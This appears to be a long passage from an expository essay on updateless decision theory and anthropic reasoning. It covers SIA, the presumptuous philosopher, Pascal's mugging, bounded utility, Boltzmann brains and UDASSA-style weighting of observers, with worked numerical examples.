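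In the individual results that Tewolde and colleagues highlight, the step-by-step methods found the best policy whenever Gurobi finished and so established which policy was best. But on one random problem they did worse than Gurobi, which had reached a value of 0.69 when time ran out, compared with 0.65 for regret matching+ and 0.55 for gradient descent. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all the step-by-step methods settle on a policy arbitrarily far below the best.

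### Acting as if populous universes were more probable

The match between UDT and SIA is simplest when each instance of the agent adds its own separate amount of value to a universe. Let P(w) be the prior probability of universe w, n(w) the number of instances there with the agent's current observation, and v(w, a) the value that one instance adds by taking action a. A UDT agent that cares about total value picks the action with the highest

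Σ P(w) × n(w) × v(w, a).

An agent that follows CDT and SIA gives each universe w a probability proportional to P(w) × n(w), and counts only the value v(w, a) that its own act adds. Its expected value is the same sum the UDT agent computes, apart from a constant factor, so both agents make the same choice. The UDT agent uses the number of instances, n(w), to estimate what its policy achieves, while the CDT agent uses it to estimate where it is.

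Suppose two universes have equal prior probability, and one contains a single instance of an agent while the other contains a thousand. Each instance can press a button that adds 1 unit of value in the large universe but destroys 100 in the small one. For a UDT agent, a policy of pressing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450. An agent that follows CDT and SIA is almost certain that it is in the large universe and values pressing at 1,000/1,001 − 100/1,001, or about 0.9. Both agents press, although the UDT agent still gives each universe a weight of 1/2.

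If the UDT agent cared about the average per instance instead, pressing would be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5, and it would refuse. The policies also differ in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts without running a copy, because SIA then gives no weight to the universe with the reward, but the UDT agent still pays. A CDT agent can make the same choice only if it considers that it might be the prediction itself, as Cooper and colleagues propose.

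Where the match holds, a UDT agent with additive values acts as if universes with many instances of itself were more probable. Because n(w) has no upper limit in the sum, a universe with a tiny prior can still dominate the choice if it contains enough instances.

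## How large numbers of observers outweigh small probabilities

Suppose an updateless agent is deciding whether to act or refrain when it makes a certain observation. If its instances contribute additively, changing the policy from refraining to acting changes expected utility by

Σ P(w) × n(w) × s(w),

where the sum runs over all the universes w on the agent's list. As before, P(w) is the prior probability of w and n(w) is the number of instances there that receive the observation. The stake, s(w), is how much utility changes when one instance acts instead of refraining. The agent should act if the sum is positive.

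This formula is a simplification for exposition and not part of UDT's definition. It assumes that:

- every instance in a universe has the same stake, whatever the other instances do, and the agent cares about the total;
- nothing else of value, such as a predictor's payment, depends on how the agent responds to this observation;
- the agent's responses to other observations stay fixed;
- the agent values each universe independently of the others, and the sum is finite.

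Consider an agent whose prior covers two universes, an ordinary one that is almost certain and a crowded one with a probability of one in a million:

| Universe | Prior | Instances | Stake per instance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999999 | 1 | +100 | about +100 |
| Crowded | 0.000001 | 10¹² | −1 | −1,000,000 |

The agent should refrain, giving up an almost certain gain of 100. The crowded universe would determine the policy even if it had only a little over 100 million instances. But a large number of instances is not enough by itself, because those with almost no stake, which may include short-lived observers, add little to the sum.

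Evidence affects this sum only through n(w), because the prior never changes. If the observation could not occur in the crowded universe, n(w) would be zero there and the agent would act. If the observation is merely unlikely there, n(w) can still be large. Suppose that universe runs the agent's decision procedure 10²⁴ times and one run in a trillion receives the observation. Then n(w) is 10¹², so the agent refrains.

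An agent that followed CDT and SIA would also refrain, because it would put the odds at a million to one in favor of being in the crowded universe.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom invented the best-known example of large numbers of observers outweighing other considerations, as an argument against SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković use it in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* to reply to Ken Olum, who defends SIA. In the example, set in 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. T1 implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion. The theoretical arguments favour neither, but a simple experiment will rule one out. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely than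 T1.

Bostrom and Ćirković consider this close to a reductio ad absurdum of SIA. Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories really had equal priors.

The philosopher's argument depends on how many observers are in his own situation, which need not rise with the total population. Armstrong points out that if each universe contained exactly one presumptuous philosopher, he should consider the theories equally likely. He would be more likely to exist in the larger universe, but any given observer there would be less likely to be him, and the two effects cancel. The same is true of the UDT formula, since n(w) counts only instances that receive the agent's observation.

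In a second version of the story, theories T3 and T4 imply universes of the same size, but under T4 observers are a trillion times denser. The physicists offer the philosopher a bet on their experiment. He wins $1,000 if it favours T4 and loses $10,000 if it favours T3. The experiment favours T3, and he pays. Because the experiment gives a misleading result one time in a million, the physicists propose to repeat it with the same bet. The philosopher accepts because he still gives T3 a probability of only one in a million. Bostrom and Ćirković think he is making a fool of himself.

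A UDT agent that cares about total winnings would also accept the second bet. Suppose there are N such philosophers if T3 is true and a trillion times N if T4 is true. Under T3, nearly all N see the first result favour T3 and then lose $10,000 each on the second bet. Under T4, only one philosopher in a million sees that result, but this is still a million times N philosophers, and nearly all of them win $1,000. With equal priors, the policy of accepting has an expected gain of about $500 million for every philosopher who would exist under T3.

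If the agent cares about average winnings per philosopher instead, accepting loses $10,000 under T3 and gains a tenth of a cent under T4, so the agent declines. The first bet is also bad by this measure, because it risks $10,000 to win $1,000 at even odds.

### What an updateless philosopher would risk

Dai turned the original story into a decision problem in 2009. The philosopher can save one dollar by skipping the experiment and relying on T2, but if T1 is true, a power plant designed using T2 will later blow up and kill someone. Both theories keep their prior of 1/2. Since T2 implies a trillion times as many instances, skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills.

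Dai compared this to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Even if they agree completely about the physics, someone who adds up small benefits without limit will skip the experiment, while someone who thinks no number of saved dollars can make up for a death will pay for it. A reader of Dai's essay pointed out that this means a utility maximiser who accepts SIA should run a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar.

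In a later discussion, Dai described the bets an updateless agent would accept. In his example, everyone in both universes is born an adult who follows UDT and is immediately offered a bet that wins $1 if T2 is true and loses $1 if T1 is true. Since everyone will respond alike, accepting in effect moves wealth from T1 universes to T2 universes. An average utilitarian who gives T1 and T2 equal weight is indifferent, because the average falls by as much under T1 as it rises under T2. A total utilitarian accepts, because there are far more winners than losers.

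If the same people receive the offer again after looking around, they should change their odds only if what they have seen is more likely under one theory than the other. Dai thought most people have both total and average utilitarian intuitions, which would explain why SIA seems right in some thought experiments and wrong in others.

Armstrong reaches the same conclusions with ADT and adds the case of a selfish philosopher. In his retelling, the smaller universe has only a trillion observers, so the ratio is a trillion trillion to one. A total utilitarian should accept bets at those odds. A psychologically selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he knows his counterparts will bet as he does but doesn't care what they win. A physically selfish philosopher, who cares only about a particular body, should bet like the total utilitarian, because that body is much more likely to exist in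 the larger universe.

Armstrong argues that the total utilitarian's bet is no more counterintuitive than maximising expected utility with large utilities and very small probabilities. This is a limited defence, because maximising expected utility in such cases leads to a well-known paradox.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the paradox in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger says that we live in a simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to use them to create and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger than that.

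The mugger's story is very improbable, but the number of victims hardly affects its probability under a universal prior, which gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the program that produces it. A short program can compute 3^^^^3, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would base everything it did on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. A person would dismiss the mugger, but Yudkowsky could not say which principle justified doing so, and he offered no solution.

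Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, works through the arithmetic in a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet. The mugger claims that he has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal gives this claim a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, while the money in his wallet is worth one. He sees no flaw in this reasoning and hands over the wallet. The mugger's powers are finite, so Pascal can't escape the conclusion by rejecting infinite values.

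The crowded universe has the same effect on UDT agents as the mugging, but the total stake is large because there are so many instances, each with a stake of only 1, whereas in the mugging a single decision has a vast stake. The agent also has no threatening stranger to distrust, since the crowded universe is among the possibilities it considers from the start. The mugging is a problem for anyone who maximises an unbounded expected utility, whether or not they update, so it is not an objection specific to UDT.

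Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a reply that keeps ordinary decision theory. They compare it to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager: for every god who rewards belief, there might be another who punishes it. A tiny probability of a great reward can likewise be discounted if there are many symmetric possibilities.

*Pascal's Mugging* had already pointed out that replies of this kind work only if finite quantities cancel almost exactly. Suppose the agent's prior also includes a mirror universe with 10¹² instances and a stake of +1 each. If its probability is 1.1 in a million and that of the crowded universe is 1 in a million, the two together contribute +100,000, which is still a thousand times as much as the ordinary universe contributes. The ordinary universe would decide the policy only if the other two universes' probabilities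 matched to within about one part in ten thousand.

### When the number of instances is infinite

If a universe contains infinitely many instances, its contribution is infinite for any nonzero prior and stake, however small, so it outweighs every finite universe. If acting gains something in one such universe and loses something in another, the sum is undefined.

The same problem can occur when every universe is finite. If each theory in an endless list has half the prior of the one before but implies a trillion times as many observers, the expected number of observers is infinite. SIA fails here because it divides each theory's weight by this infinite total, which gives every theory a probability of zero. A UDT agent that cares about totals has a similar problem, since the theories' contributions grow without limit down the list. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, under a universal prior,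 the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded. An agent with an unbounded one therefore has this problem even without a mugger.

Armstrong considers it an advantage of ADT that it can still work where SIA and SSA break down. He says that infinite numbers of observers cause no difficulty if the agent has bounded utilities or a finite number of options. Bounded utilities are enough, but a finite number of options doesn't seem to be, because an agent can't compare even two options if both have infinite or undefined value.

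Another approach is to compare densities by counting the instances within a large region around the agent and then letting the region grow. If one infinite universe has a trillion times as many instances per region as another, that ratio holds as the region grows, and a total utilitarian can bet much as in the finite case. But totals over infinite populations can depend on the order of counting. If infinitely many instances gain 1 and infinitely many lose 1, the running total rises forever when the agent counts two winners for every loser and falls forever when it counts two losers for every winner. Counting outwards from the agent's own position picks one order, but a utilitarian has no obvious reason to favour that position.

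In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) surveys many such problems and concludes that they defeat the hope of a simple utilitarianism that accepts every strange consequence. In an earlier essay, he imagined God creating one infinite set of copies of a person if a coin lands heads and two such sets if it lands tails. SIA seems to give no reason to favour tails, although it would if the numbers were finite. He found it especially galling that SIA makes people certain that they live in an infinite universe but provides no way to reason about one.

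### Bounded utility and average values

In the finite example, the agent gave up a gain of 100 for the sake of the crowded universe. It has at least four ways to respond:

| Response | Ordinary universe | Crowded universe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap gains and losses in any universe at 10,000 | +100 | −0.01 | Act |
| Average over instances | +100 | −0.000001 | Act |
| Divide each universe's prior by the number of people affected | +100 | −0.000001 | Act |
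| Accept the original sum | +100 | −1,000,000 | Refrain |

If utility is bounded, a universe can contribute no more to expected utility than its prior probability multiplied by the largest possible gain or loss. With a cap of 10,000, the crowded universe can't contribute more than a hundredth of a unit, however many instances it has. Any cap below about 100 million would lead the agent to act. A bound also makes expected utilities converge when the number of instances is infinite.

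But further losses stop mattering once the total passes the cap. If the agent could prevent 99% of the losses in the crowded universe, the remaining 10 billion would still be far beyond the cap, so the rescue would be worth nothing. A utility function that levels off gradually would give the rescue only a little value. Many people would accept a limit on how good or bad their own lives could be, but it is harder to believe that a catastrophe stops getting worse as the number of victims grows.

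A bound also protects the agent only against universes that are improbable enough. If the crowded universe had a prior of 2%, it would contribute −200 even with the cap of 10,000, and the agent would refrain. Similarly, a bound limits what a mugger can offer but does not make every mugging fail.

Averaging removes the number of instances from the calculation, so the crowded universe counts as a loss of 1 with a probability of one in a million. But the agent would also ignore the number of instances if the two universes were equally probable. Acting would then be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5, so the agent would impose a loss on a trillion instances to benefit one.

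Averaging also works only if the agent leaves other people out of the average. Suppose each universe contains another 10¹⁵ people whose welfare counts. Acting then raises the average in the ordinary universe by 100/10¹⁵ and lowers it in the crowded universe by almost 10¹²/10¹⁵. Weighted by the priors, the loss is again about 10,000 times the gain, so the agent refrains. The same sensitivity to outsiders made Armstrong's average utilitarian change the price she would pay for a coupon.

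### Penalties for large numbers

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different fix in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Few people can be in a position to determine the fate of a vast number of others, so a claim to be in that position should start with a correspondingly low probability. This adjustment became known as the leverage penalty. It divides the prior of a claim to control N people's lives by about N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

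Yudkowsky later had reservations about the penalty. An agent that uses it would refuse to believe any theory on which it could affect enough people, even if the evidence for that theory looked overwhelming by ordinary standards. It would also take a mugger exactly as seriously as his evidence warranted, however many lives he claimed to hold, which Yudkowsky found odd. He still found no better candidate than a prior that penalises both complexity and leverage.

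The reasoning behind the penalty doesn't fit the crowded universe well. It relies on people with unusual power being rare, but no instance in the crowded universe has unusual power. Each controls a stake of 1, and the loss is large only because a trillion of them follow the same policy. A UDT agent also doesn't ask how likely it is to be the rare person with power over others, so that argument gives it no reason to lower a universe's weight. The agent could still build the penalty into its prior and divide by the number of people the policy affects, as the table does, but this cancels n(w) and needs a separate justification.

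Olum had proposed a similar penalty to protect SIA from the presumptuous philosopher. He imagined a stranger who asks for one dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. Most people refuse, and they would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million, so they must think a promise becomes less credible at least as fast as it grows. Olum suggested that a theory might likewise become less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. In the example, if the crowded universe were a trillion times as large as the ordinary one, its contribution would shrink to a millionth of a unit.

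Bostrom and Ćirković object that scientific simplicity means making few assumptions and involves no bias against large amounts of matter or space. Cosmologists accept enormous universes, and many think the universe is infinite. They also note that the two theories have equal priors by stipulation, so a penalty on larger universes changes the case instead of explaining it. Such a penalty also makes no difference in their second version of the case, where T3 and T4 describe universes of the same size. A penalty on the number of observers would cover that version, but they consider it equally unjustified. It would also cancel SIA, so it wouldn't help SIA's defenders.

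Dai has argued for a different kind of discount, which weights individuals unequally according to a measure of complexity but leaves the probability of their universes unchanged.

### Accepting the result

The remaining option is to accept the sum and refrain. Carlsmith makes the best-developed case for tolerating this kind of result, although he is defending SIA, not UDT. He argues that SIA is better than SSA, and that SIA's supporters should consider biting the "bullet" of the presumptuous philosopher.

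Carlsmith compares the presumptuous philosopher to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Philosophers who tried to avoid the repugnant conclusion often ended up with theories that had worse consequences, and some came to think it was worth accepting for the sake of a simple theory. Carlsmith sees the same pattern in attempts to avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, especially in the arbitrary reference classes of SSA. He also thinks that this conclusion follows from the reasoning that gives 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, so it is hard to reject one and keep the other.

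Carlsmith grants that anyone can invent more observers faster than a listener can lower her credence in them, for instance by claiming that an unimaginable number of copies of her are hidden in her closet. But expected utility theory has the same problem with huge numbers of lives, and people don't conclude that lives are not worth saving. He thinks one can worry about the problem without giving up SIA, but he doesn't claim that everyone should accept the philosopher's conclusion.

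Yudkowsky has made the more empirical point in the philosopher's favour that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so someone who had always predicted this would have done well. A reader objected that the steady-state theory lost to the Big Bang theory despite implying a larger universe. Yudkowsky answered that the universe still turned out to be very big, though not in the way the steady-state theory described.

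The result is easier to accept under UDT in one respect, because the agent can agree with the physicists about how probable each theory is and need not be confident that it lives in the crowded universe. But its actions are no less strange. It gives up 100 in a universe it considers almost certain, and it would do so again in every similar choice. If someone then added a universe with a prior of 10⁻¹² and 10²⁴ instances, each with a stake of +1, that universe would contribute +10¹² and the agent would act after all. An even more crowded universe could reverse the decision again.

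## Boltzmann brains and other short-lived observers

The crowded universe is hypothetical, but some theories that cosmologists take seriously describe something much like it. They predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, conscious observers that form by chance out of scattered matter, with false memories, and usually dissolve at once. Some would be exact duplicates of a living person, so a UDT agent has to consider them among its own instances.

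### Why there might be so many

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the orderly universe we see arose as a rare fluctuation in a much more disordered one. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) recounts Arthur Eddington's objection that the same reasoning favours smaller fluctuations, down to the smallest that could briefly support a conscious thought. Small fluctuations are exponentially more likely than large ones, so under Boltzmann's proposal most observers would be isolated brains.

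The modern problem arises even without that proposal, in any universe that lasts forever, or nearly so, and has random fluctuations that could create conscious observers. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes these two conditions from the physicist Sean Carroll. The standard cosmological model seems to meet both, as Maggiani explains in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*. If dark energy stays constant, space will keep expanding and become almost empty, but its horizon will still give off thermal radiation at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Brains could then keep forming by chance forever, though extremely rarely. Ordinary observers need something like a star, and stars exist only for a finite time, as Page (2017) notes in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*.

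Physicists disagree about whether such empty space really fluctuates in the required way. Maggiani argues that the standard model is reliable only over a limited range, and that physicists should not extend it to the immense times at which Boltzmann brains would dominate. This may well be right, but it helps a UDT agent less than it helps a physicist. The agent keeps a brain-filled universe at its prior weight, and no observation reduces the number of its instances there to zero, because endless fluctuations would produce brains with every possible memory, including the memory of proving that Boltzmann brains do not exist.

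### A belief that undermines itself

The usual argument starts from cosmological evidence which suggests that most observers with a given person's experiences are Boltzmann brains. A principle of indifference then implies that she is probably one of them. *Forcing Anthropics* points out that most Boltzmann brains would have much less orderly experiences than hers. But Carroll (2017) argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that the real problem is the brains that match ordinary observers exactly.

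If she accepts the conclusion, she should think that her memories, including what she remembers about physics, arose at random. She then has no reason to believe the cosmology that led her to that conclusion. Carroll calls theories with this consequence cognitively unstable, because they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". He proposes giving them a prior probability of zero or close to it. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) objects that this test also counts against the standard model of our own universe.

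Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, raises a stranger objection. Suppose people build sensors that will create a multitude of deceived simulated minds if a nuclear war starts. Anyone who gives almost no probability to a world full of deceived minds must then expect the sensors either to fail mysteriously or to prevent nuclear war.

Elga (2025) argued in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion. He imagines someone who swallows a pill from what she thinks is an aspirin bottle, then reads on the label that the drug makes people hallucinate random labels. Believing the label seems to remove her only reason for believing it. But if she was already certain that she would see those words only after taking the drug, seeing them proves that she took it, whether or not she can read labels accurately. If she also considered other explanations,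 such as a mislabelled bottle or failing eyes, she can stably conclude that something is wrong without deciding what.

In the cosmological case, Elga thinks that a person who accepts indifference might conclude that the universe is small. Her orderly experience is much more likely for a human than for a randomly formed brain, and this could outweigh her evidence for a large universe. He notes that his model assumes a rule similar to SSA. SIA seems to block this conclusion, because it counts how many observers share her experience, and even a tiny share of an enormous population can be an enormous number. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, warn that arguments on both sides easily become circular, because they rely on hidden assumptions about memory and the reliability of data.

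### The updateless answer

A UDT agent can act without settling any of this, because a brain that dissolves before its choice has any effect makes no difference to which policy is best.

Suppose there are two possible cosmologies, Small and Large, each with a prior of 1/2. Each contains 100 physicists, whose measurements identify the right cosmology 99% of the time. Large also contains 10⁵⁰ Boltzmann brains that seem to remember a measurement favouring Large. Anyone with that memory must decide whether to build an instrument that is worth 10 if Large is true and −10 if Small is true.

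| Who remembers a result favouring Large | Prior | Number | Stake | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists in Large | 1/2 | 99 | +10 | +495 |
| Physicists in Small | 1/2 | 1 | −10 | −5 |
| Boltzmann brains in Large | 1/2 | 10⁵⁰ | 0 | 0 |

The total is +490, so the physicist should build the instrument, just as she would if she had never heard of Boltzmann brains. She doesn't have to assume that her memory is accurate, because her policy specifies what to do given the memory, and the memory is right 99 times out of 100 in the cases where her response matters.

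An agent that follows CDT and SIA would also build the instrument, but it would be almost certain that it was a Boltzmann brain.

The updateless answer requires the brains' stake to be zero, or so small that it remains negligible when multiplied by their number. If each brain lost just 10⁻⁴⁷ when its instance of the policy chose to build, together they would contribute −500 and reverse the decision. In a universe that produces brains forever, any fixed stake above zero would be enough to reverse it.

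Some fluctuations would be much larger than a brain. Maggiani mentions Boltzmann solar systems and galaxies, whose inhabitants could live full lives. These inhabitants would mostly have the same stakes in everyday choices as ordinary people, so taking them into account would do little to change an everyday policy. It could change a policy about building telescopes, since the distant galaxies in their records might not exist.

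### Choosing to be happy

Even a very brief observer's feelings may matter to it. Armstrong asks whether someone with many Boltzmann duplicates has a duty to be happy, so that they will be happy too. He thinks inferring such a duty is a mistake typical of EDT. Her happiness only determines which of the existing brains are her duplicates, and doesn't make any of them happy.

He compares this to a letter in which a reliable predictor truthfully tells her that her house has termites if and only if she will not send £1,000. Paying doesn't get rid of any termites; it only affects whether the predictor sends her the letter.

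Whether Armstrong's argument works depends on when the brains' moods arise. Suppose chance assembles a million brains with a person's memories, half of them already happy and half already sad. Her mood determines which half are her duplicates, but 500,000 brains are happy either way, so Armstrong is right. Now suppose that all million start out neutral and last long enough to follow the same reasoning as she does and feel the result. If that reasoning leads to cheering up, all million end up happy, and otherwise none do. Their mood now depends logically on her decision, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem.

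Armstrong accepts this second case. He requires that a brain last about a second or more and that its decision affect what it feels next. The happiness of such brains can then dominate the choice of a total utilitarian who follows UDT, even if she is almost certain that she isn't one. A selfish follower of CDT would count their happiness only in proportion to her probability of being one.

His calculations suggested that brains from quantum fluctuations would be too short-lived to matter, and that longer-lived ones could form in an expanding universe but would be far rarer. If the universe lasts forever, it will still contain infinitely many of the longer-lived kind. Armstrong's practical advice is that the argument gives a person a reason to cheer herself up only while she is thinking about it, because it concerns only brains going through the same reasoning.

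### Exercise or chocolate

A choice from an online discussion of Boltzmann brains shows how a near-term reward can defeat the updateless answer. A person can spend the next hour lifting weights, which pays off later, or eating chocolate, which pays off immediately. Suppose lifting weights is worth 10, all of it after the hour ends, and chocolate is worth 1, spread evenly over the hour. A long-lived instance gains 9 by lifting weights instead of eating chocolate, while an instance that vanishes at the end of the hour loses 1. If gains add up, the best policy depends on how many brief instances there are:

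| How long the brief instances last | Loss to each from lifting weights | Number per long-lived instance above which chocolate is better |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 9 |
| Ten minutes | 1/6 | 54 |
| One second | 1/3,600 | 32,400 |

One participant in the discussion imagined a button that would save 10⁴⁰ future lives. Even this payoff might lose to a small immediate pleasure, because a fluctuation large enough to contain that future is far rarer than one just large enough to contain a person and a false view of her surroundings. An agent that added up gains in this way would favor immediate rewards over long-term ones.

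Another participant replied that anyone who survives for more than a moment has strong evidence that she is not a Boltzmann brain. But a new brain can falsely remember having survived for an hour. Long-lived brains are still rarer than brief ones, because chance has to either keep producing a tolerable environment or assemble a stable one at the start, but this doesn't limit their number in an eternal universe.

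A simpler response is to care less about Boltzmann brains. One participant would lift weights because she cares much more about the versions of herself that have a future. UDT permits this, but she would be choosing to disregard a pleasure that is as real to the short-lived versions as it is to her.

Short-lived observers don't require exotic physics either. An operator could copy an agent, run the copy for ten minutes and delete it. By the figures above, 55 such runs for every long-lived instance would be enough to make chocolate the better policy. Unlike Boltzmann brains, these copies are limited in number by the cost of computing, and they can reliably carry out a decision and experience its results. A copy also has much more at stake than ten minutes of comfort if its answer determines what its operator does next, even leaving aside simulations built to influence a predictor.

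### Leaving out false memories

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* restricts updateless choice to exclude brains with false memories. In their theory, an agent exists in a universe if physics there runs the agent's source code. The agent chooses a policy in advance, judging each policy by its worst case over a set of probability distributions. They think it would not be "fair" to hold the agent responsible for copies that someone starts up with fake memories.

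Their fairness condition makes the policy responsible for the agent's action after a given history only if two things are true:

- The universe also runs the agent at every earlier stage of that history, and the actions in the history are the ones the policy would have chosen.
- Any computer the agent has consulted in that history gave correct results.

An agent's experiences must continue from its earlier ones. Otherwise, the agent treats its own action as an outside event. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains that this continuity is logical rather than physical. Someone who wakes from an anaesthetic meets the condition because her experiences resume where they stopped. A brain that appears with memories of a life nobody lived doesn't meet it, because it has no earlier experiences to resume.

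The condition is motivated by learning, not by Boltzmann brains. An agent can't learn from experience if it must plan for the possibility that all its experience is fake, so without some such condition nobody could prove that it learns well. The condition is therefore principled as a requirement for learning, but ad hoc as an account of what an agent should care about, since a brain with false memories can still enjoy chocolate. Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative, and they had not proved any of the guarantees that motivated it.

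The condition also excludes fewer observers than it first seems to. A duplicate of a real person meets it, because all the earlier stages of that person's life occurred, even though the duplicate didn't live through them. A ten-minute simulation that starts from the person's real memories meets it too. In an eternal universe, separate fluctuations might even produce every stage of a life that nobody lived through in sequence, which would seem to satisfy the condition as written.

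Duplicates do little harm in this theory for a different reason: the number of copies doesn't count. Kosoy asks whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, is running one copy of a program or two. She concludes that the number of copies is not well defined, and that the agent should consider only whether a computation runs at all. A trillion identical brains then matter no more than one. A selfish agent values an outcome by how well its best-off copy does, so it still has reason to lift weights if one long-lived instance benefits, however many duplicates last only an hour.

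In the original infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, so it cannot want fewer suffering brains to exist. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove this restriction.

### Bias against deceived observers

In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a 2026 draft, Dogramaci, Goldstein and other philosophers examine a similar restriction on beliefs, a rule that gives deceived observers a lower prior than undeceived ones in the same world. They express this bias as a discount factor. If the factor is 0.1, being a particular deceived observer is a tenth as probable as being a particular undeceived one.

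They consider it because indifference leaves only bad options. A person with strong evidence that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains must either reject that evidence or think that she is massively deceived. Pittard gives a similar diagnosis in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025) had argued in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain* that evidence for vast numbers of Boltzmann duplicates does not confirm that one is a Boltzmann brain. The 2026 draft, which they co-wrote, accepts that two of their arguments against indifference relied on questionable assumptions.

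If there were one ordinary observer and 10⁵⁰ deceived duplicates, the discount factor on each duplicate would have to be below 10⁻⁵⁰ for an observer to think she was probably the ordinary one.

Even a mild bias has odd effects on ordinary beliefs. Suppose Monday's observer is undeceived, and a fair coin is tossed that night. Tuesday's observer will be deceived if it lands heads and undeceived if it lands tails. If the bias is combined with SSA and the discount factor is 0.1, someone who knows that it is Monday should give heads a probability of 20/31 before the coin is tossed. Combining the bias with SIA restores the probability to 1/2, but another problem remains. A person about to look at a red wall, who suspects that trick lighting might be deceiving her, would become more confident that the lighting is normal just by opening her eyes. She knows this in advance, so she could make herself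 more confident whenever she liked.

Dogramaci and colleagues also find it hard to say who counts as deceived. If deceived observers are those whose rational beliefs are badly wrong, the definition is circular, because the bias is supposed to help determine which beliefs are rational. The fairness condition avoids this circularity because it depends on which computations the universe has run. But it tests only memory, so a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat would satisfy it.

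A UDT agent could instead apply the discount in its values, by caring less about deceived instances. It could then give a fair coin a probability of 1/2 and keep its beliefs about the lighting unchanged when it opened its eyes. It would still need to specify which instances are deceived and explain why being deceived should make their pleasures and pains count for less.

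## Weighting observers by how simply they can be described

An agent that cares less about deceived observers has to decide who counts as deceived. Another kind of discount avoids this question because it is based only on how many bits of information it takes to single an observer out. Observers who take more bits to single out get less weight. In a crowded universe, nearly everyone is hard to single out, so each observer counts for very little.

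### The universal prior

This discount extends the universal prior, which favours hypotheses that short programs can produce. To define the prior, choose a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it bits from tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so the weight of a program falls by half for each extra bit. The prior probability of some data x is the combined weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

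P(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ,

where L is the length of each program. No program may be the beginning of another, which stops the weights from adding up to more than 1.

Someone who has seen the digits 0101 can predict the next one by comparing the weights of 01010 and 01011. This method is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff. Its main advantage is that its total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most roughly the length of that predictor's program. Its main drawback is that nobody can compute it, because no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print something.

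Carlsmith's favourite argument for giving longer programs less weight is that there are infinitely many programs. At most a thousand of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so all programs beyond some length must have less. But this argument does not require the weight to halve with each additional bit. As Carlsmith admits, someone could give longer programs *more* weight up to any finite length.

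### From universes to observers

UDASSA applies the universal prior to observers. LessWrong's *UDASSA* explains that the name combines "universal distribution" (another term for the universal prior) with "absolute self-selection assumption". Dai proposed the idea on his mailing list in the late 1990s, and the programmer Hal Finney wrote short summaries of it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, brought it to a wider audience in 2011. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), he claimed that his only addition was a more concrete plan for calculating the probabilities of quantum mechanics. Dai has since rejected UDASSA.

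The theory assigns weights to observers at particular moments, according to the programs that would print what they experience. Its supporters usually assume that the shortest such program has two parts. One part simulates a universe, and the other finds the observer in it and reads out her experience. If these take U and L bits, her weight is

2⁻ᵁ × 2⁻ᴸ.

A UDT agent can use these weights instead of simply counting instances. It multiplies each instance's stake by the prior of its universe, 2⁻ᵁ, and by its location weight, 2⁻ᴸ, then adds the results.

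Suppose one universe contains a single observer, and an equally simple one contains 2⁴⁰ identical observers, or about 1.1 trillion. Numbering them takes 40 binary digits, so locating any one of them takes 40 more bits than locating the single observer. Each has 2⁻⁴⁰ of the single observer's weight, so all 2⁴⁰ together have the same weight as the single observer.

The agent gave up a gain of 100 because the crowded universe had about a million instances, each with a stake of −1. If each takes 40 more bits to locate than the instance in the ordinary universe, the crowded universe contributes about −0.0000009 instead of −1,000,000. The ordinary universe contributes +100, so the agent acts.

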